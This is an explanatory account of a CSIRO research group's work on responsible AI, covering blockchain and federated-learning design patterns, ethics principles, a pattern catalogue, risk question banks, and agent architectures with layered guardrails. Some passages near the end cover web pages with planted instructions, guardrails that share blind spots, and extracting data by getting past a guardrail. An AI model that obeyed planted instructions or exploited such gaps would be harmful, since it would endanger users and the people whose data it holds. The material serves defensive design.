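# Liming Zhu's responsible AI research group at CSIRO: people, work and influence

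## The people and the design methods they started from, up to 2021

The Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO) is Australia's national science agency. A group of software engineers there works on responsible AI, the practice of building and using AI to benefit people and society while keeping the risk of harm low. For example, a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications might have staff check whether the system rejects people because of where they live, and let rejected applicants appeal to a person. Many organisations have written principles for responsible AI, and the CSIRO group turns these into designs and checklists that developers can use. Liming Zhu is the research director and Qinghua Lu leads the group.

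Their method comes from software architecture, the branch of software engineering concerned with the large parts of a system and how they connect. Its basic unit is the design pattern, a named, reusable solution to a recurring design problem, written down with its context, benefits and drawbacks. For example, a computer's recycle bin addresses the problem of people deleting files by mistake. The owner can recover a deleted file, but it takes up disk space until someone empties the bin. A pattern catalogue is a set of patterns described in one common format, with the links between them. A reference architecture is a template showing the parts a type of system needs and how they connect, which designers can adapt much as home buyers adapt a builder's standard floor plan.

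The group's later work also concerns foundation models and agents. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which developers build other systems. For example, the language model behind a chatbot can also be used to sort a company's email. An agent is an AI system that receives a goal, then chooses and carries out steps towards it, often using other software. Asked to arrange a weekend away, an agent might compare trains, check the user's calendar and pay for the tickets.

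### Who leads what

Zhu worked at National ICT Australia (NICTA), an information technology research institute, from 2006 to 2015 and rose to lead a research group there. His staff page, CSIRO's *Dr Liming Zhu*, lists his current fields as AI engineering, responsible and safe AI, privacy, cybersecurity and digital resilience, a wider range than any one group's work. He headed Data61, CSIRO's data and digital research unit, in 2025 and 2026, the last years before its merger, which the CSIRO Staff Association reported in *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with manufacturing amalgamation* (2026).

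Lu runs the Software Systems Research Group, according to CSIRO's *Dr Qinghua Lu*. An undated biography from the publisher InformIT, *Qinghua Lu*, describes her as leading Data61's "Responsible AI science team". Mark Staples previously led Data61's Software Systems group, according to CSIRO's *Mark Staples*. He works on software engineering, software architecture and blockchain, and his only contributions relevant here are the two blockchain works discussed below.

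Xiwei (Sherry) Xu, a principal research scientist, was the first author of most of the blockchain research. In 2021 she belonged to Data61's Architecture and Analytics Platforms team, according to Donnellan's *CSIRO's Data61 researcher named one of the most impactful in the world* (2021). Jon Whittle became director of Data61 in July 2020 (CSIRO, 2020). He came from Monash University, where he was dean of information technology, and later co-wrote the responsible AI catalogue with Lu, Zhu and Xu. Zhenchang Xing, the last to arrive, moved from the Australian National University in March 2022, according to the dates in the TUM Institute for Advanced Study's *Zhenchang Xing*, so he was not at CSIRO for the work up to 2021. CSIRO's *Zhenchang Xing* describes him as science leader of the software engineering for AI (SE4AI) team.

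### Blockchain as a part of a system

Zhu was working on reference architectures before blockchain emerged. One of his earlier projects, LIXI, produced one for exchanging loan data between firms in Australia's lending industry. CSIRO formed Data61 in 2016 by combining its Digital Productivity flagship with NICTA, according to Kooperation international, a German portal on research cooperation.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in matching copies, with no single owner. Its best-known use in 2016 was Bitcoin. In *The Blockchain as a Software Connector*, Xu, Pautasso and colleagues (2016) considered its role in software architecture. Software architects divide a system into components, which do the work, and connectors, which carry data and coordination between them. A shared database can serve as a connector. A blockchain can too, because it lets components agree on a common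 record without trusting a central party or one another.

Once the blockchain has that place in the diagram, whether to use one becomes an ordinary design decision. Suppose several companies need to track the same shipment. If they share a database, one company has to run it and the rest have to trust that company. A blockchain removes the need for that trust, but new entries take longer to settle and every participant may be able to read them. The architect compares the two connectors on qualities such as speed, privacy and security, and picks the one that suits the job. Xu and colleagues, who presented the work under Data61's name, said they drew on experience from real projects. Their argument rests on that experience rather than on an experiment, but other architects evidently found it useful. The field's main conference, the International Conference on Software Architecture, gave the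 work a Most Influential Paper award in 2026.

An architect who had chosen to use a blockchain still had to decide which kind. Blockchains came in many configurations, and there was little reliable product data for comparing them. To help with this choice, *A Taxonomy of Blockchain-Based Systems for Architecture Design* (Xu, Weber and colleagues, including Staples and Zhu, 2017) classified their main architectural features and set out how the principal design choices affect performance and other qualities. *A Pattern Collection for Blockchain-based Applications* (Xu, Pautasso and colleagues, including Zhu and Lu, 2018) then offered solutions to particular problems. A typical pattern deals with large files, which are expensive to copy to every computer on the network. The designer stores the file elsewhere and puts only a short digital fingerprint of it on the chain. Anyone can then detect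 tampering, but if the stored file is lost, the chain cannot restore it.

Xu, Ingo Weber and Staples set out the architectural approach in a 2019 textbook, *Architecture for Blockchain Applications*. By then the researchers had a routine for immature technologies. They surveyed the variants, recorded the recurring solutions and their drawbacks, and combined them into one description of the system. They next tried this routine on a form of machine learning.

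### Sin Kit Lo and federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one model without pooling their data. Google introduced the idea in 2016, and the usual example is a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. A central server sends an initial model to the phones. Each phone trains its copy on what its owner types and sends back only the updated model, not the text. The server merges the copies into a new global model and repeats the cycle until the model stops improving.

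Sin Kit Lo worked at Data61 while doing his doctorate at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), which he completed with the thesis *Software Architecture Design for Federated Learning Systems* (2023). Lu and Zhu co-authored the three papers that form the early stages of his doctoral research.

He started by reviewing what others had built. For *A Systematic Literature Review on Federated Machine Learning*, Lo, Lu and colleagues (2020) searched six databases for work from January 2016 to January 2020 and got 1,074 hits. Two researchers screened the papers independently and called in a third where they disagreed. They kept 225 and found six more by following citations, for a total of 231. Most of the applications in these papers were prototypes or simulations, and few had reached production. The most common task by far was recognising handwritten characters, a standard laboratory exercise.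 The reviewers classified 183 papers as testing solutions that nobody had yet put into practice, and only 13 as investigating a problem in working practice. Four in ten papers did not state how the data was spread across the devices. This matters because a model that does well when every device holds similar data may do badly on real phones, whose owners type very differently. The review also notes that an attacker can sometimes recover private information from the updates that devices return, even though privacy is the main selling point of federated learning.

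The pattern collection followed in January 2021. In *Architectural Patterns for the Design of Federated Learning Systems*, Lo, Lu and colleagues (2021) described 14 patterns: three for managing devices, four for managing models, three for training and four for merging results. They drew on the 231 papers, 22 newer ones and 22 real-world applications. Support for the patterns is uneven. They counted 31 papers from the review and three applications for the secure aggregator, which protects models while devices and the server exchange them. They found no real-world application for six of the 14 patterns, and two others came only from real-world applications.

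Every entry has the same headings. In the client selector entry, for example, the context is a system in which training takes many rounds and each round uses communication and computing resources. The problem is that the server cannot easily handle a huge number of phones in every round. The entry lists two "forces", the considerations that the designer has to balance. Phones differ in power and connection, so slow ones hold up the round, and they hold different data, so a phone's local model may work well for its owner but few other people. The solution is for the server to select the participants before each round. It can choose them by their resources (such as whether a phone is idle and on Wi-Fi), by the amount and quality of their data, or by how well their earlier models performed.

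Rounds then finish sooner, and fewer phones drop out. But if the server keeps skipping old phones, the keyboard may never learn words that mainly their owners use. To rank the phones, the server must also collect details of their processors, bandwidth and online status every round, which gives up some of the privacy that made federated learning attractive. The entry ends with known uses, including Google's original algorithm, FedAvg.

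Another pattern, the model co-versioning registry, has more to do with accountability. A task of 100 rounds on 100 devices produces 10,000 local models and 100 global ones. The registry records which local models went into each global model, so that an operator can trace a fault to the device that caused it. These records require extra storage. Lo and colleagues suggest a blockchain as one way to keep them, because it is hard to alter, which connects the group's work on federated learning with its work on blockchain.

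*FLRA* (Lo, Lu and colleagues, June 2021) combines the 14 patterns with nine mandatory parts in a reference architecture. The mandatory parts range from the job creator that starts the training to the monitor that tracks the finished model's performance. The patterns are optional, and an architect adds one where the system needs it, for instance a message compressor if the phones have slow connections.

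Lo and colleagues compared the template with the literature, with machine learning architectures from companies including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and with their own project experience, but nobody built a system to test it. Because the template was drawn from much the same material, the comparison is weak evidence that following it leads to a better architecture, though it is good evidence that the parts exist in real systems. A sequel, *Decision Models for Selecting Federated Learning Architecture Patterns* (2022), mapped requirements to patterns to help architects choose between them, and was again checked against existing designs.

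Compagnucci, Pinciroli and Trubiani (2025), working outside CSIRO, later measured the effects of six of Lo's patterns. For *Experimenting Architectural Patterns in Federated Learning Systems*, they programmed the patterns into a simulator where an architect can switch them on singly or together and record the computing overhead and the model's accuracy. They found that patterns can make a system more efficient, but that one combination added overhead that reduced the benefit. An architect could easily miss this in the 2021 collection, because each entry weighs the benefits and drawbacks of a single pattern.

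### The ethics principles of 2019

Lo's patterns treat privacy and accountability as qualities to weigh against speed and cost. In Australian policy they had meanwhile become ethical principles, and Data61 had a hand in that too. In April 2019 the government put out for comment a discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework*, by Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues at Data61. Zhu, Lu and Xu were not among its authors. The paper proposed eight principles, and after the consultation the government revised them and published the final eight in November 2019:

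- human, societal and environmental wellbeing: AI should do people and the environment good
- human-centred values: it should respect people's rights, diversity and freedom to choose
- fairness: it should not discriminate unfairly or shut people out
- privacy protection and security: it should keep personal data private and safe
- reliability and safety: it should dependably do its intended job
- transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when AI significantly affects them
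- contestability: people should be able to challenge the use or outcome of a system that significantly affects them
- accountability: identifiable people should answer for what the system does

The principles are voluntary and describe results without prescribing a design. A developer working on the bank's loan system may accept contestability, for instance, and still not know what the system should record about each refusal, how long to keep that record, or who should be able to reverse the decision. Lu, Zhu and their colleagues worked on such questions next, and their answers became the responsible AI catalogue.

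## From ethics principles to a catalogue of practices, 2021 to 2023

Before writing any guidance, the group asked developers how they were coping with the principles. Lu, Zhu and colleagues interviewed 21 CSIRO scientists and engineers between February and April 2021 for *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021). Ten worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five in land and water. Each received a summary of the eight principles before the interview, which covered the ethical issues that had come up in their AI projects and how they had dealt with those issues, or thought they could.

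Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy and security in 17. Contestability came up in eight, and human-centred values, which cover human rights, diversity and personal autonomy, in only three.

Some projects had handled an issue well. On one clinical system, doctors could send a patient for further review even if the AI had not flagged the patient as high risk. The same interviewee's team had sometimes chosen a slightly less accurate model because they could explain its predictions. But many teams assessed ethical risks only once during development, although a system that keeps learning from new data may behave differently a year later. They seldom wrote ethical aims as requirements that someone could check. When two principles conflicted, developers usually followed one and overrode the other. They also disagreed about what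 the principles required. One thought explanations were unnecessary once a system was known to work most of the time.

All 21 interviewees worked for one organisation and had either answered a call for volunteers or been recommended by other interviewees. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this but believe the findings hold for most teams developing AI. That is doubtful for at least one finding, that projects paid little attention to the design of the whole system. Most interviewees did research and concentrated on the AI model, so they had less reason than a bank's developers, for example, to think about the surrounding software.

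### A template for ethical patterns

The same paper proposes a template for turning principles into patterns. Unlike Lo's entries, it has fields for who should use a pattern, at what stage, and how closely the pattern relates to each principle. The table shows the template filled in for the "decision mode switcher", which lets a person overrule an AI system or switch it off.

| Field | Entry for the decision mode switcher |
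|---|---|
| Type of approach | Product |
| Objective | Trust |
| Target users | Architects |
| Impacted stakeholders | Employees, management, consumers, regulators |
| Lifecycle stage | Design |
| Relevance to principles (selection) | High for reliability and safety and for human-centred values; medium for wellbeing; low for fairness |
| Mechanisms | User appeal, operator override, kill switch, decommissioning, reversal of a decision |
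| Applicability | High |
| Benefits | More safety, contestability and autonomy |
| Drawbacks | More development effort; limited use in systems that must react almost instantly |
| Known uses | Tesla Autopilot, Waymo, Baidu's autonomous minibus |

The objective can be trust or trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is how well a system meets the principles, and trust is how well its users believe it does. People may distrust a sound system or rely too much on a poor one.

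Two papers in 2022 widened the plan. In *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argued that most AI researchers were looking for solutions in algorithms, but that the problems span every component of a system and every stage of its development. The paper won an ACM Distinguished Paper Award, according to Lu's biography on the website of SIGGRAPH Asia, a computer graphics conference. *Responsible-AI-by-Design*, by Lu, Zhu, Xu and Whittle, collected patterns to build into the AI system itself.

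### The Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue

*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) brought all of this together. For the September 2023 version, the team searched five academic databases and search engines for work published up to July 2022. They also reviewed the first ten pages of Google results, because companies and governments often describe their practices on websites rather than in journals. They based the search terms on the eight principles and excluded anything that discussed only high-level principles or only algorithms. This left 205 academic sources and 69 others. The figure of 69 understates the amount of material because they counted each company once, so Microsoft's 13 tools and solutions are a single source.

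They sorted the patterns into three classes. Governance patterns are for regulators, managers and teams and range from laws and certificates to ethics committees and staff training. Process patterns are for developers and cover the stages of a project from requirements through design, coding and testing to operation. Product patterns are parts or features of the system, such as a switch that turns the AI off.

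The 2023 text describes 55 patterns (24 governance, 17 process and 14 product). A paper on chatbots from the same year, discussed below, gives a total of 63, including 22 product patterns, but lists only 21 of those. The seven product patterns it adds to the list mostly protect data, reduce bias or explain a model's output.

The bank's loan system can illustrate one pattern from each class. Suppose the bank bought the system from a vendor, which assembled it from other firms' components. If one of those components has a security flaw, the bank may not know that it is affected. The governance pattern for this problem is the *responsible AI software bill of materials*, a list of each component's name, version, supplier and dependencies, along with who compiled the list and when. When someone reports a flaw, the bank can check whether its system contains the component. The drawback is that the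 list needs frequent updating as the system changes. The known uses are Dependency-Track, which tracks components, and two standard formats, SPDX and CycloneDX.

The *ethical user story* is a process pattern. Many software teams work from a list of short "user stories", each describing something that a user wants. Ethical principles tend not to get onto the list. With this pattern, the team answers questions printed on a set of cards and turns the answers into stories, such as "As a refused applicant, I want to know how to appeal." The team can then trace each story back to the people it came from and forward to the work done on it. The method is hard to scale to large projects. Its known uses are two sets of cards, one with 25 cards and another, called ECCOLA, with 21.

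The *ethical black box* is a product pattern modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. After an accident or near miss, investigators may be unable to find out what a system did and why. The ethical black box continuously records the system's inputs, internal state, decisions and effects, with the time and place of each, which gives investigators evidence and helps developers improve the system. The drawback is that designers must work out which ethical measures to record and where to store them. The known use is RoBoTIPS, a research project that aims to build such a recorder for social robots.

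The entry explains why to keep a record and roughly what belongs in it, but leaves the choice of data and storage to the designer. A developer of the loan system would still have to decide exactly what to record about each refusal. This may be unavoidable, because the pattern is meant for cars, robots and banks.

The known uses also vary greatly in strength as evidence. Dependency-Track and the two formats serve software in general, and RoBoTIPS was still under development. One known use listed for independent oversight of AI is the US board that investigates aviation accidents. Such examples show that a practice exists somewhere, but they seldom show that it makes an AI system more responsible. Lu and colleagues planned to test the catalogue's usefulness in industrial projects but had not yet done so.

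They also listed the responsible AI tools of Microsoft, Google, IBM, Meta and Amazon. Most of the tools work on the model and deal with privacy, security, reliability, fairness or explanation. Contestability and human-centred values get much less attention, as they did in the interviews at CSIRO.

Some of Lo's federated learning patterns survive in the catalogue. The co-versioning registry now tracks versions of data, code, settings and ordinary software components as well as local and global models. The incentive registry rewards device owners for taking part in federated learning, but in the catalogue it can also record rewards for an AI system's own ethical behaviour, which Lu and colleagues admit is hard to measure. The secure aggregator appears in the chatbot paper's longer list. Another product pattern, the federated learner, represents federated learning as a whole. Its entry in the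 2021 paper already included several of Lo's other patterns as mechanisms, among them the client registry and the client cluster.

Lu, Zhu, Whittle and Xu turned the catalogue into a book, *Responsible AI: Best Practices for Creating Trustworthy AI Systems*, which Addison-Wesley published at the end of 2023.

### Bills of materials in practice

The group studied how one of the governance patterns, the software bill of materials, was used in practice. After attackers slipped malicious code into products of the software company SolarWinds, the US government issued an order in May 2021 requiring its software suppliers to provide bills of materials. A 2022 industry report found that 90% of 412 organisations had started using them or planned to. For *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (Xia, Bi and colleagues, 2023), Boming Xia, of Data61 and UNSW, and his co-authors interviewed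 17 practitioners from 13 organisations, condensed the interviews into 26 statements, and ran a survey on those statements that drew 65 valid responses from 15 countries.

Among practitioners, 86% agreed that the benefits of bills of materials outweigh the costs. But 83% said that third-party components generally come without one, and 88% said that organisations do not produce one for all the software they make or use. Three quarters said that there are very few tools for reading them, so customers who receive one may have little idea what to do with it.

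A list may also be wrong, and about half of the respondents agreed that there is no way to check whether one is accurate and complete. One interviewee described how a release engineer might alter the list at the last minute because the customer would otherwise refuse the product.

The sample is small, and it probably overstates adoption because Xia and colleagues discarded 27 responses from people unfamiliar with bills of materials, who are presumably less likely to use them. A separate study, *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders* (2023), gathered 150 responses from five groups, including AI developers, and only 84 indicated familiarity with bills of materials.

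Xia and colleagues then extended the idea to AI. A list of software components leaves out much of what determines how an AI system behaves, above all its training data. Their "AIBOM" therefore also covers the data, model, code and settings, and shows which versions belong together. Because these change whenever developers retrain the model, Xia and colleagues suggest keeping them in separate co-versioning registries to avoid reissuing the whole list each time.

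The survey gives this design only limited support. Of the respondents, 48% agreed that AI software needs a different kind of bill of materials, and 25% disagreed. Some interviewees thought adding the AI packages to an ordinary bill of materials would be enough.

### A bank's chatbot as a worked example

The group produced a fuller demonstration with Yuxiu Luo of Westpac, an Australian bank, and Mingjian Tang of the software company Atlassian. *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes the development of a customer service chatbot on IBM's Watson Assistant platform. It lists the risks at each of six stages, from planning to monitoring, and recommends patterns to address them.

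One of these risks arises at the design stage. The chatbot needs sample questions to learn to recognise what customers are asking. Records of real calls would be best but are hard to obtain, and bank staff who know the subject often make the questions up. If those staff have similar backgrounds, the chatbot may learn only their way of asking. A customer who speaks English as a second language, for example, might then get the wrong answer or none.

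The paper recommends several patterns at this point:

- *Responsible AI risk assessment* has someone check whether the staff differ enough in age, culture, gender and expertise.
- *Diverse team* then calls for a broader group to write the questions and answers.
- *Ethics training* gives that group practical instruction in responsible AI.
- *Data requirements throughout the entire lifecycle* has developers specify what the sample questions must contain, including any that come from outside the bank.

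The bank's subject experts also carry out the ethical acceptance tests. The choice of people matters because staff who wrote the questions and then test the chatbot may overlook the same customers both times. After release, an ethical black box can keep the conversations for experts or auditors to review.

Teams can catch such problems earlier, during planning. In one of the paper's user stories, an Indigenous customer wants the chatbot to reply in both English and an Indigenous language. The team rewrites this as a requirement that every response offer an Indigenous language option, which a tester can check.

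Lu and colleagues also found gaps in the catalogue while working through the example, so they added two patterns for evaluating the chatbot once it is running, *k-fold cross validation* and *blind testing*.

They say the exercise demonstrates that the catalogue is useful. It does show that a team can find a relevant pattern at every stage, but they did not compare the chatbot with one built without the patterns or report whether customers got better answers. The claim that a diverse team "can effectively eliminate bias" needs such evidence, but the known uses listed in the catalogue are diversity programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta.

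### The question bank

The chatbot paper recommends a risk assessment at every stage, so assessors need to know what to ask. Governments and companies had already written many questions. In *QB4AIRA*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2023) collected 382 from five sources: the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, the European Union's checklist for trustworthy AI, Canada's algorithmic impact assessment, the New South Wales government's assurance framework, and Microsoft's impact assessment guide. They merged questions on similar topics, which reduced the total to 293, and sorted these under Australia's eight principles.

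Each question belongs to one of three levels. Under transparency, an executive might ask whether all users can understand the system's output, a manager whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start, and a developer whether the team tried to use the simplest model possible. An organisation can begin with the broad questions and go into detail only where it sees a risk.

The 2023 version has 71 questions on human, societal and environmental wellbeing but only four on contestability, because only two of the five frameworks included any on it. It would give little help to a bank that wanted to know whether refused applicants could really challenge a decision.

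Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) describe the later version, which has 245 questions, in *Responsible AI Question Bank*. They added ten questions from the EU's AI Act and 22 from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and revised and shortened the rest. Accountability grew from 36 questions to 57, wellbeing shrank from 71 to 14, and contestability stayed at four. They also added one summary question for each principle and marked where each question belongs in the development process.

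Some of these changes came from a trial on eight projects at an Australian national research organisation, evidently CSIRO. In early 2023, assessors interviewed each project team for 90 minutes, using three to five questions per principle. They returned a few months later with more detailed questions. The leader of a drug discovery project realised during the interview that they had not considered who owned the chemical formulas held in university repositories. Across the projects, accountability had the most medium and high risks, largely because teams had not written down who was responsible for what. Participants found the questions useful but said there were too many and some did not suit their project's stage.

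The question bank then became the basis for part of a framework that helps investors judge how companies use AI. The project ran from April 2023 to April 2024 and engaged 28 companies. Investors and industry experts helped cut the bank to 42 questions and asked for clearer wording. Lee and colleagues took the enthusiastic reception, including more than 1,000 downloads of the report in a week, as a sign of its practical value. Downloads show interest, but not whether investors used the report to assess companies.

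Most of the questions are yes-or-no questions, which Lee and colleagues warn can encourage a "checkbox mentality". A company may truthfully say that it has a risk process even if the process is poor. They therefore ask for evidence and attach a measure of quality. In the investor framework, for example, a company asked whether it has defined its AI responsibilities is also asked to report the percentage of AI roles it has defined. They also wrote instructions to help assessors judge the answers, but had not yet extended these to the full question bank.

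Another measure, the number of AI incidents a company has reported to outsiders, is still ambiguous. A high number could mean that the company's systems often fail or that it is unusually open about failures.

The same paper also proposes a score for compliance with the AI Act that has the weakness its authors warn against. An organisation answers 21 questions, and each "yes" adds one point:

S = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q₂₁

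A score of 21 counts as full compliance. Lower scores count as partial compliance if they reach a threshold the user chooses, and as non-compliance if they don't. Since all the questions have equal weight, a company with no human oversight of its system can score the same 20 points as one that has merely failed to enter its system in a database.

### Zhu's claim for software engineering

When the International Conference on Software Engineering met in Melbourne in May 2023, Zhu gave a keynote with the title *Software Engineering as the Linchpin of Responsible AI*. In the abstract, published by CHASE (2023), a smaller conference held alongside, he argued that responsible AI remained elusive despite plentiful principles and risk frameworks and progress on algorithms. Software engineering could connect the principles and frameworks to the algorithms, he argued, but it would have to change because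 some abilities of modern AI systems emerge in training, and engineers must discover and manage them afterwards.

The interviews support part of this claim, since developers at CSIRO had trouble turning principles into requirements, and engineers have long experience of writing checkable requirements. But calling software engineering the linchpin implies that the other efforts will fail without it. The catalogue gives some reason to doubt that, since 24 of its 55 patterns concern governance, and several of those, such as regulation and ethics committees, depend mainly on people who are not engineers.

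To test the thesis, researchers would have to follow similar projects with and without these methods and compare the harm from the finished systems. The group published no such comparison for the catalogue or the question bank in these years. The trial on eight projects came closest, because it uncovered risks that the teams had missed, but Lee and colleagues did not report whether the teams later fixed them.

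## Designs for AI agents and their safeguards, 2023 to 2026

Most patterns in the responsible AI catalogue suit systems whose developers decide in advance what each part does. Foundation models weaken that assumption, because one model can take over work that used to need several components. *Towards Responsible AI in the Era of ChatGPT* (2023), by Lu, Zhu and colleagues, describes how this might happen. At first the foundation model connects other components, the role Xu had given to blockchain in 2016. Later it absorbs them, until the system is little more than the model. This can remove places to put safeguards. For example, a developer can put a check between the part of a bank's loan system that reads payslips and the part that scores applicants, but not if a single model does both jobs.

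Agents go a step further, since they also choose the steps. The group's answer was a second reference architecture, first released in November 2023.

### The parts of an agent

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) based the architecture in *Towards Responsible Generative AI* on a review of 57 studies of agents and on their own projects, including an agent for scientific discovery. The example at the start of this account, an agent that arranges a weekend away, can illustrate how the parts fit together.

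The first part works out what the user wants. It can use the typed request alone or combine it with other signals, such as mouse clicks and screen recordings. Once the user confirms the goal, a generator turns it into instructions for the foundation model, usually by filling in a template.

The agent also needs a memory. Short-term memory is what fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. For the GPT-4 of the time, this was 128,000 tokens, or about 300 pages. Long-term memory is stored outside the model and holds past experience and the full history of events. The user's dislike of early trains may be stored there, but it affects the booking only if the agent retrieves it.

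The agent then plans. It can write a single chain of steps or consider several options at each step, and it can query the model once for the whole plan or again at every step. The agent itself, another agent or model, or a person can then review the plan. An execution engine carries out the plan, monitors progress and picks tools, such as a timetable service and a payment service. A coordinating agent delegates most of this work to other agents.

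The safeguards are plugins that attach to these parts. They include a risk assessor that runs continuously and a black box recorder that extends the catalogue's ethical black box to every component of the agent. Guardrails block or change inputs and outputs. An explainer describes what the agent did and why, although Lu and colleagues concede that its explanations are hard to verify. A registry holds an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) for each outside tool or model, so the agent can reject any of doubtful origin.

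Agents make it harder to tell who is at fault when a system fails, and the recorder and the registry address this problem. If the weekend agent buys a ticket for a train that no longer runs, the fault may lie with its owner, the provider of the model or the provider of the timetable, and nobody can tell which without a record of what each one supplied.

The last choice is the model. An organisation can rent an external one, fine-tune it on its own data, or train a "sovereign" model from scratch, which gives it the most control and costs the most. It can also run several versions side by side to make the agent more reliable.

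Lu and colleagues evaluated the architecture by mapping it onto two existing agents. MetaGPT assigns the roles of a software team to different agents, and HuggingGPT uses a language model to choose among other AI models. MetaGPT has counterparts to most of the architecture's parts, including the goal creator and both kinds of memory. HuggingGPT has no persona creator, the part that gives an agent its role and style. As with the federated learning architecture, the comparison shows that the parts exist in real systems, but it does not show that a team using the template would build a safer agent.

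### Yue Liu's pattern catalogue

Yue Liu, a researcher at Data61, and colleagues used the same review to build a catalogue of design patterns for agents. They started from the 57 studies, then searched company websites, documentation and other informal sources for real uses of each solution. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) presents 18 patterns and a decision model for choosing between them.

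| Job | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Understanding the request | Passive goal creator, proactive goal creator, prompt/response optimiser |
| Finding information | Retrieval augmented generation |
| Making a plan | One-shot model querying, incremental model querying, single-path plan generator, multi-path plan generator |
| Reviewing the plan | Self-reflection, cross-reflection, human reflection |
| Working with other agents | Voting-based, role-based and debate-based cooperation |
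| Connecting, checking and testing | Tool/agent registry, agent adapter, multimodal guardrails, agent evaluator |

The entries have much the same headings as the federated learning entries by Sin Kit Lo, who is also the second author of this paper. In the *passive goal creator* entry, the context is a user who explains a goal in a prompt. The problem is that people may not know how to instruct an agent and may leave the goal ambiguous. The conflicting forces are that users leave out details but expect a quick response. The solution is a component that takes the request from a dialogue window and adds related material from memory, such as earlier conversations, recently used tools, and good and bad examples.

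The interface is simple and the user can start quickly. The drawback is uncertainty, because prompts follow no standard and a vague one can mislead the agent's reasoning. If someone asks for "somewhere quiet by the sea", the agent may take the missing details from last year's trip, even though the user hated it. Known uses include HuggingGPT and an agent that divides tasks among robots.

The *proactive goal creator* deals with the same ambiguity by watching how the user works, through screen recordings, typing, gestures or eye tracking, and anticipating the goal. This makes an agent accessible to people who have trouble typing out a request. But collecting and processing a screen recording takes more resources than reading a sentence, and the recording may include a colleague's private message. Anticipating goals also gives the agent more chances to act on something the user never asked for.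 An architect who cares most about privacy would probably choose the passive version and have the agent ask the user when in doubt.

Liu and colleagues make a fair point that when an agent goes wrong, the instructions may have been at fault. But their catalogue of 18 patterns is mainly about turning a request into a good plan. Only one pattern is a guardrail, and its scope is broad.

### Guardrails in layers

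Md Shamsujjoha, Lu, Dehai Zhao and Zhu detailed the guardrail part of the design in *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (2024). The name comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared an organisation's defences to slices of cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Shamsujjoha and colleagues reviewed the literature on guardrails and classified the design choices by the quality a guardrail protects (such as privacy), the stage at which it runs, and what it inspects (such as a goal, a plan or a tool).

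The agent architecture already included several places for guardrails, and the weekend agent could use all of them. An input guardrail removes a passport number from the request before it reaches the model. A retrieval guardrail rejects a web page containing planted instructions. An intermediate guardrail checks the plan before the agent acts. An execution guardrail compares each action with a list of permitted ones, so the agent can pay a railway but not a stranger. An output guardrail checks the final message to the user.

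How much the layers help depends on how their failures are related. The chance that two checks both miss a harmful action is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two checks each miss one harmful action in ten and their failures are independent, both miss one in a hundred. If they have the same blind spots, both still miss one in ten, and the second check adds no protection. This could easily happen when the agent and its guardrails run on the same foundation model. A list of permitted payments fails for different reasons than a language model, so pairing the two works better than pairing two language models with different prompts.

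Adding layers of guardrails also increases false alarms. If two independent checks each stop 5% of legitimate actions, together they stop almost 10%. A team can therefore make an agent safer in theory but annoy its users so much that they switch the guardrails off.

An architect can use the Swiss cheese design to see where layers of checks can go, but not how often those checks will miss the same harmful cases in a given system. To find that out, the team has to run the same cases through every check and count how many get past all of them.

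### Deleting what a model has learned

Dawen Zhang, another Data61 researcher, also discusses guardrails in work on the right to be forgotten. The European Union's data protection law lets people ask an organisation to delete their personal data. If the organisation has already trained a model on that data, deleting the file does not remove its influence on the model. "Machine unlearning" methods try to remove this influence without the expense of retraining the model from scratch.

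In *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), Zhang and colleagues, including Lu and Zhu, asked whether methods for removing data from a trained model make it less fair. They compared two such methods with full retraining on three datasets commonly used in fairness research. One method, SISA, splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion request affects only one part. The other, AmnesiacML, records how each batch of data changed the model and subtracts the changes made by batches that contained the deleted data.

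The results depended on who asked for deletion. When the deleted records were a uniform sample, fairness did not necessarily change under any method. When some groups' records were more likely to be deleted, SISA produced fairer results than AmnesiacML or full retraining. Requests could plausibly be uneven in practice. If young borrowers asked a bank to delete their records more often than older ones did, the remaining data would represent young borrowers poorly. A bank that chose its method on speed alone could miss the effect on fairness.

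Zhang and colleagues turned to language models in *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023). A search engine can comply with a removal request by removing a link from its results, but a language model has no entry for a person that an engineer could delete. The paper discusses several remedies. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence training. Unlearning and model editing change the trained model, and a guardrail stops the model from repeating the information. The guardrail is the quickest to install, but the information stays in the model, and anyone who gets around the guardrail may still extract it.

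Agents have since widened the problem, because personal data now also ends up outside the model. In the group's own reference architecture, long-term memory keeps the entire history of events, and the black box recorder keeps every input and output, possibly in a blockchain log that nobody can alter. Such a log helps with accountability, but personal data in it can't be erased when someone asks to be forgotten. The off-chain storage pattern from 2018 partly solves this, since the operator can still delete a record stored outside the blockchain.

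### Evaluating a design: the tax assistant Luna

By 2024 many researchers were testing foundation models, but fewer were testing the systems built around them. Boming Xia, Lu, Zhu and Xing proposed a framework for evaluating these systems in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (2024). It gives AI researchers, software engineers and regulators a shared vocabulary, classifies the elements of an evaluation, and maps evaluations to the stages of development and the people responsible at each. The main argument is that a model's test scores aren't enough to establish whether a system is safe, because access to tools changes what the model can do. The paper reports no test results of its own.

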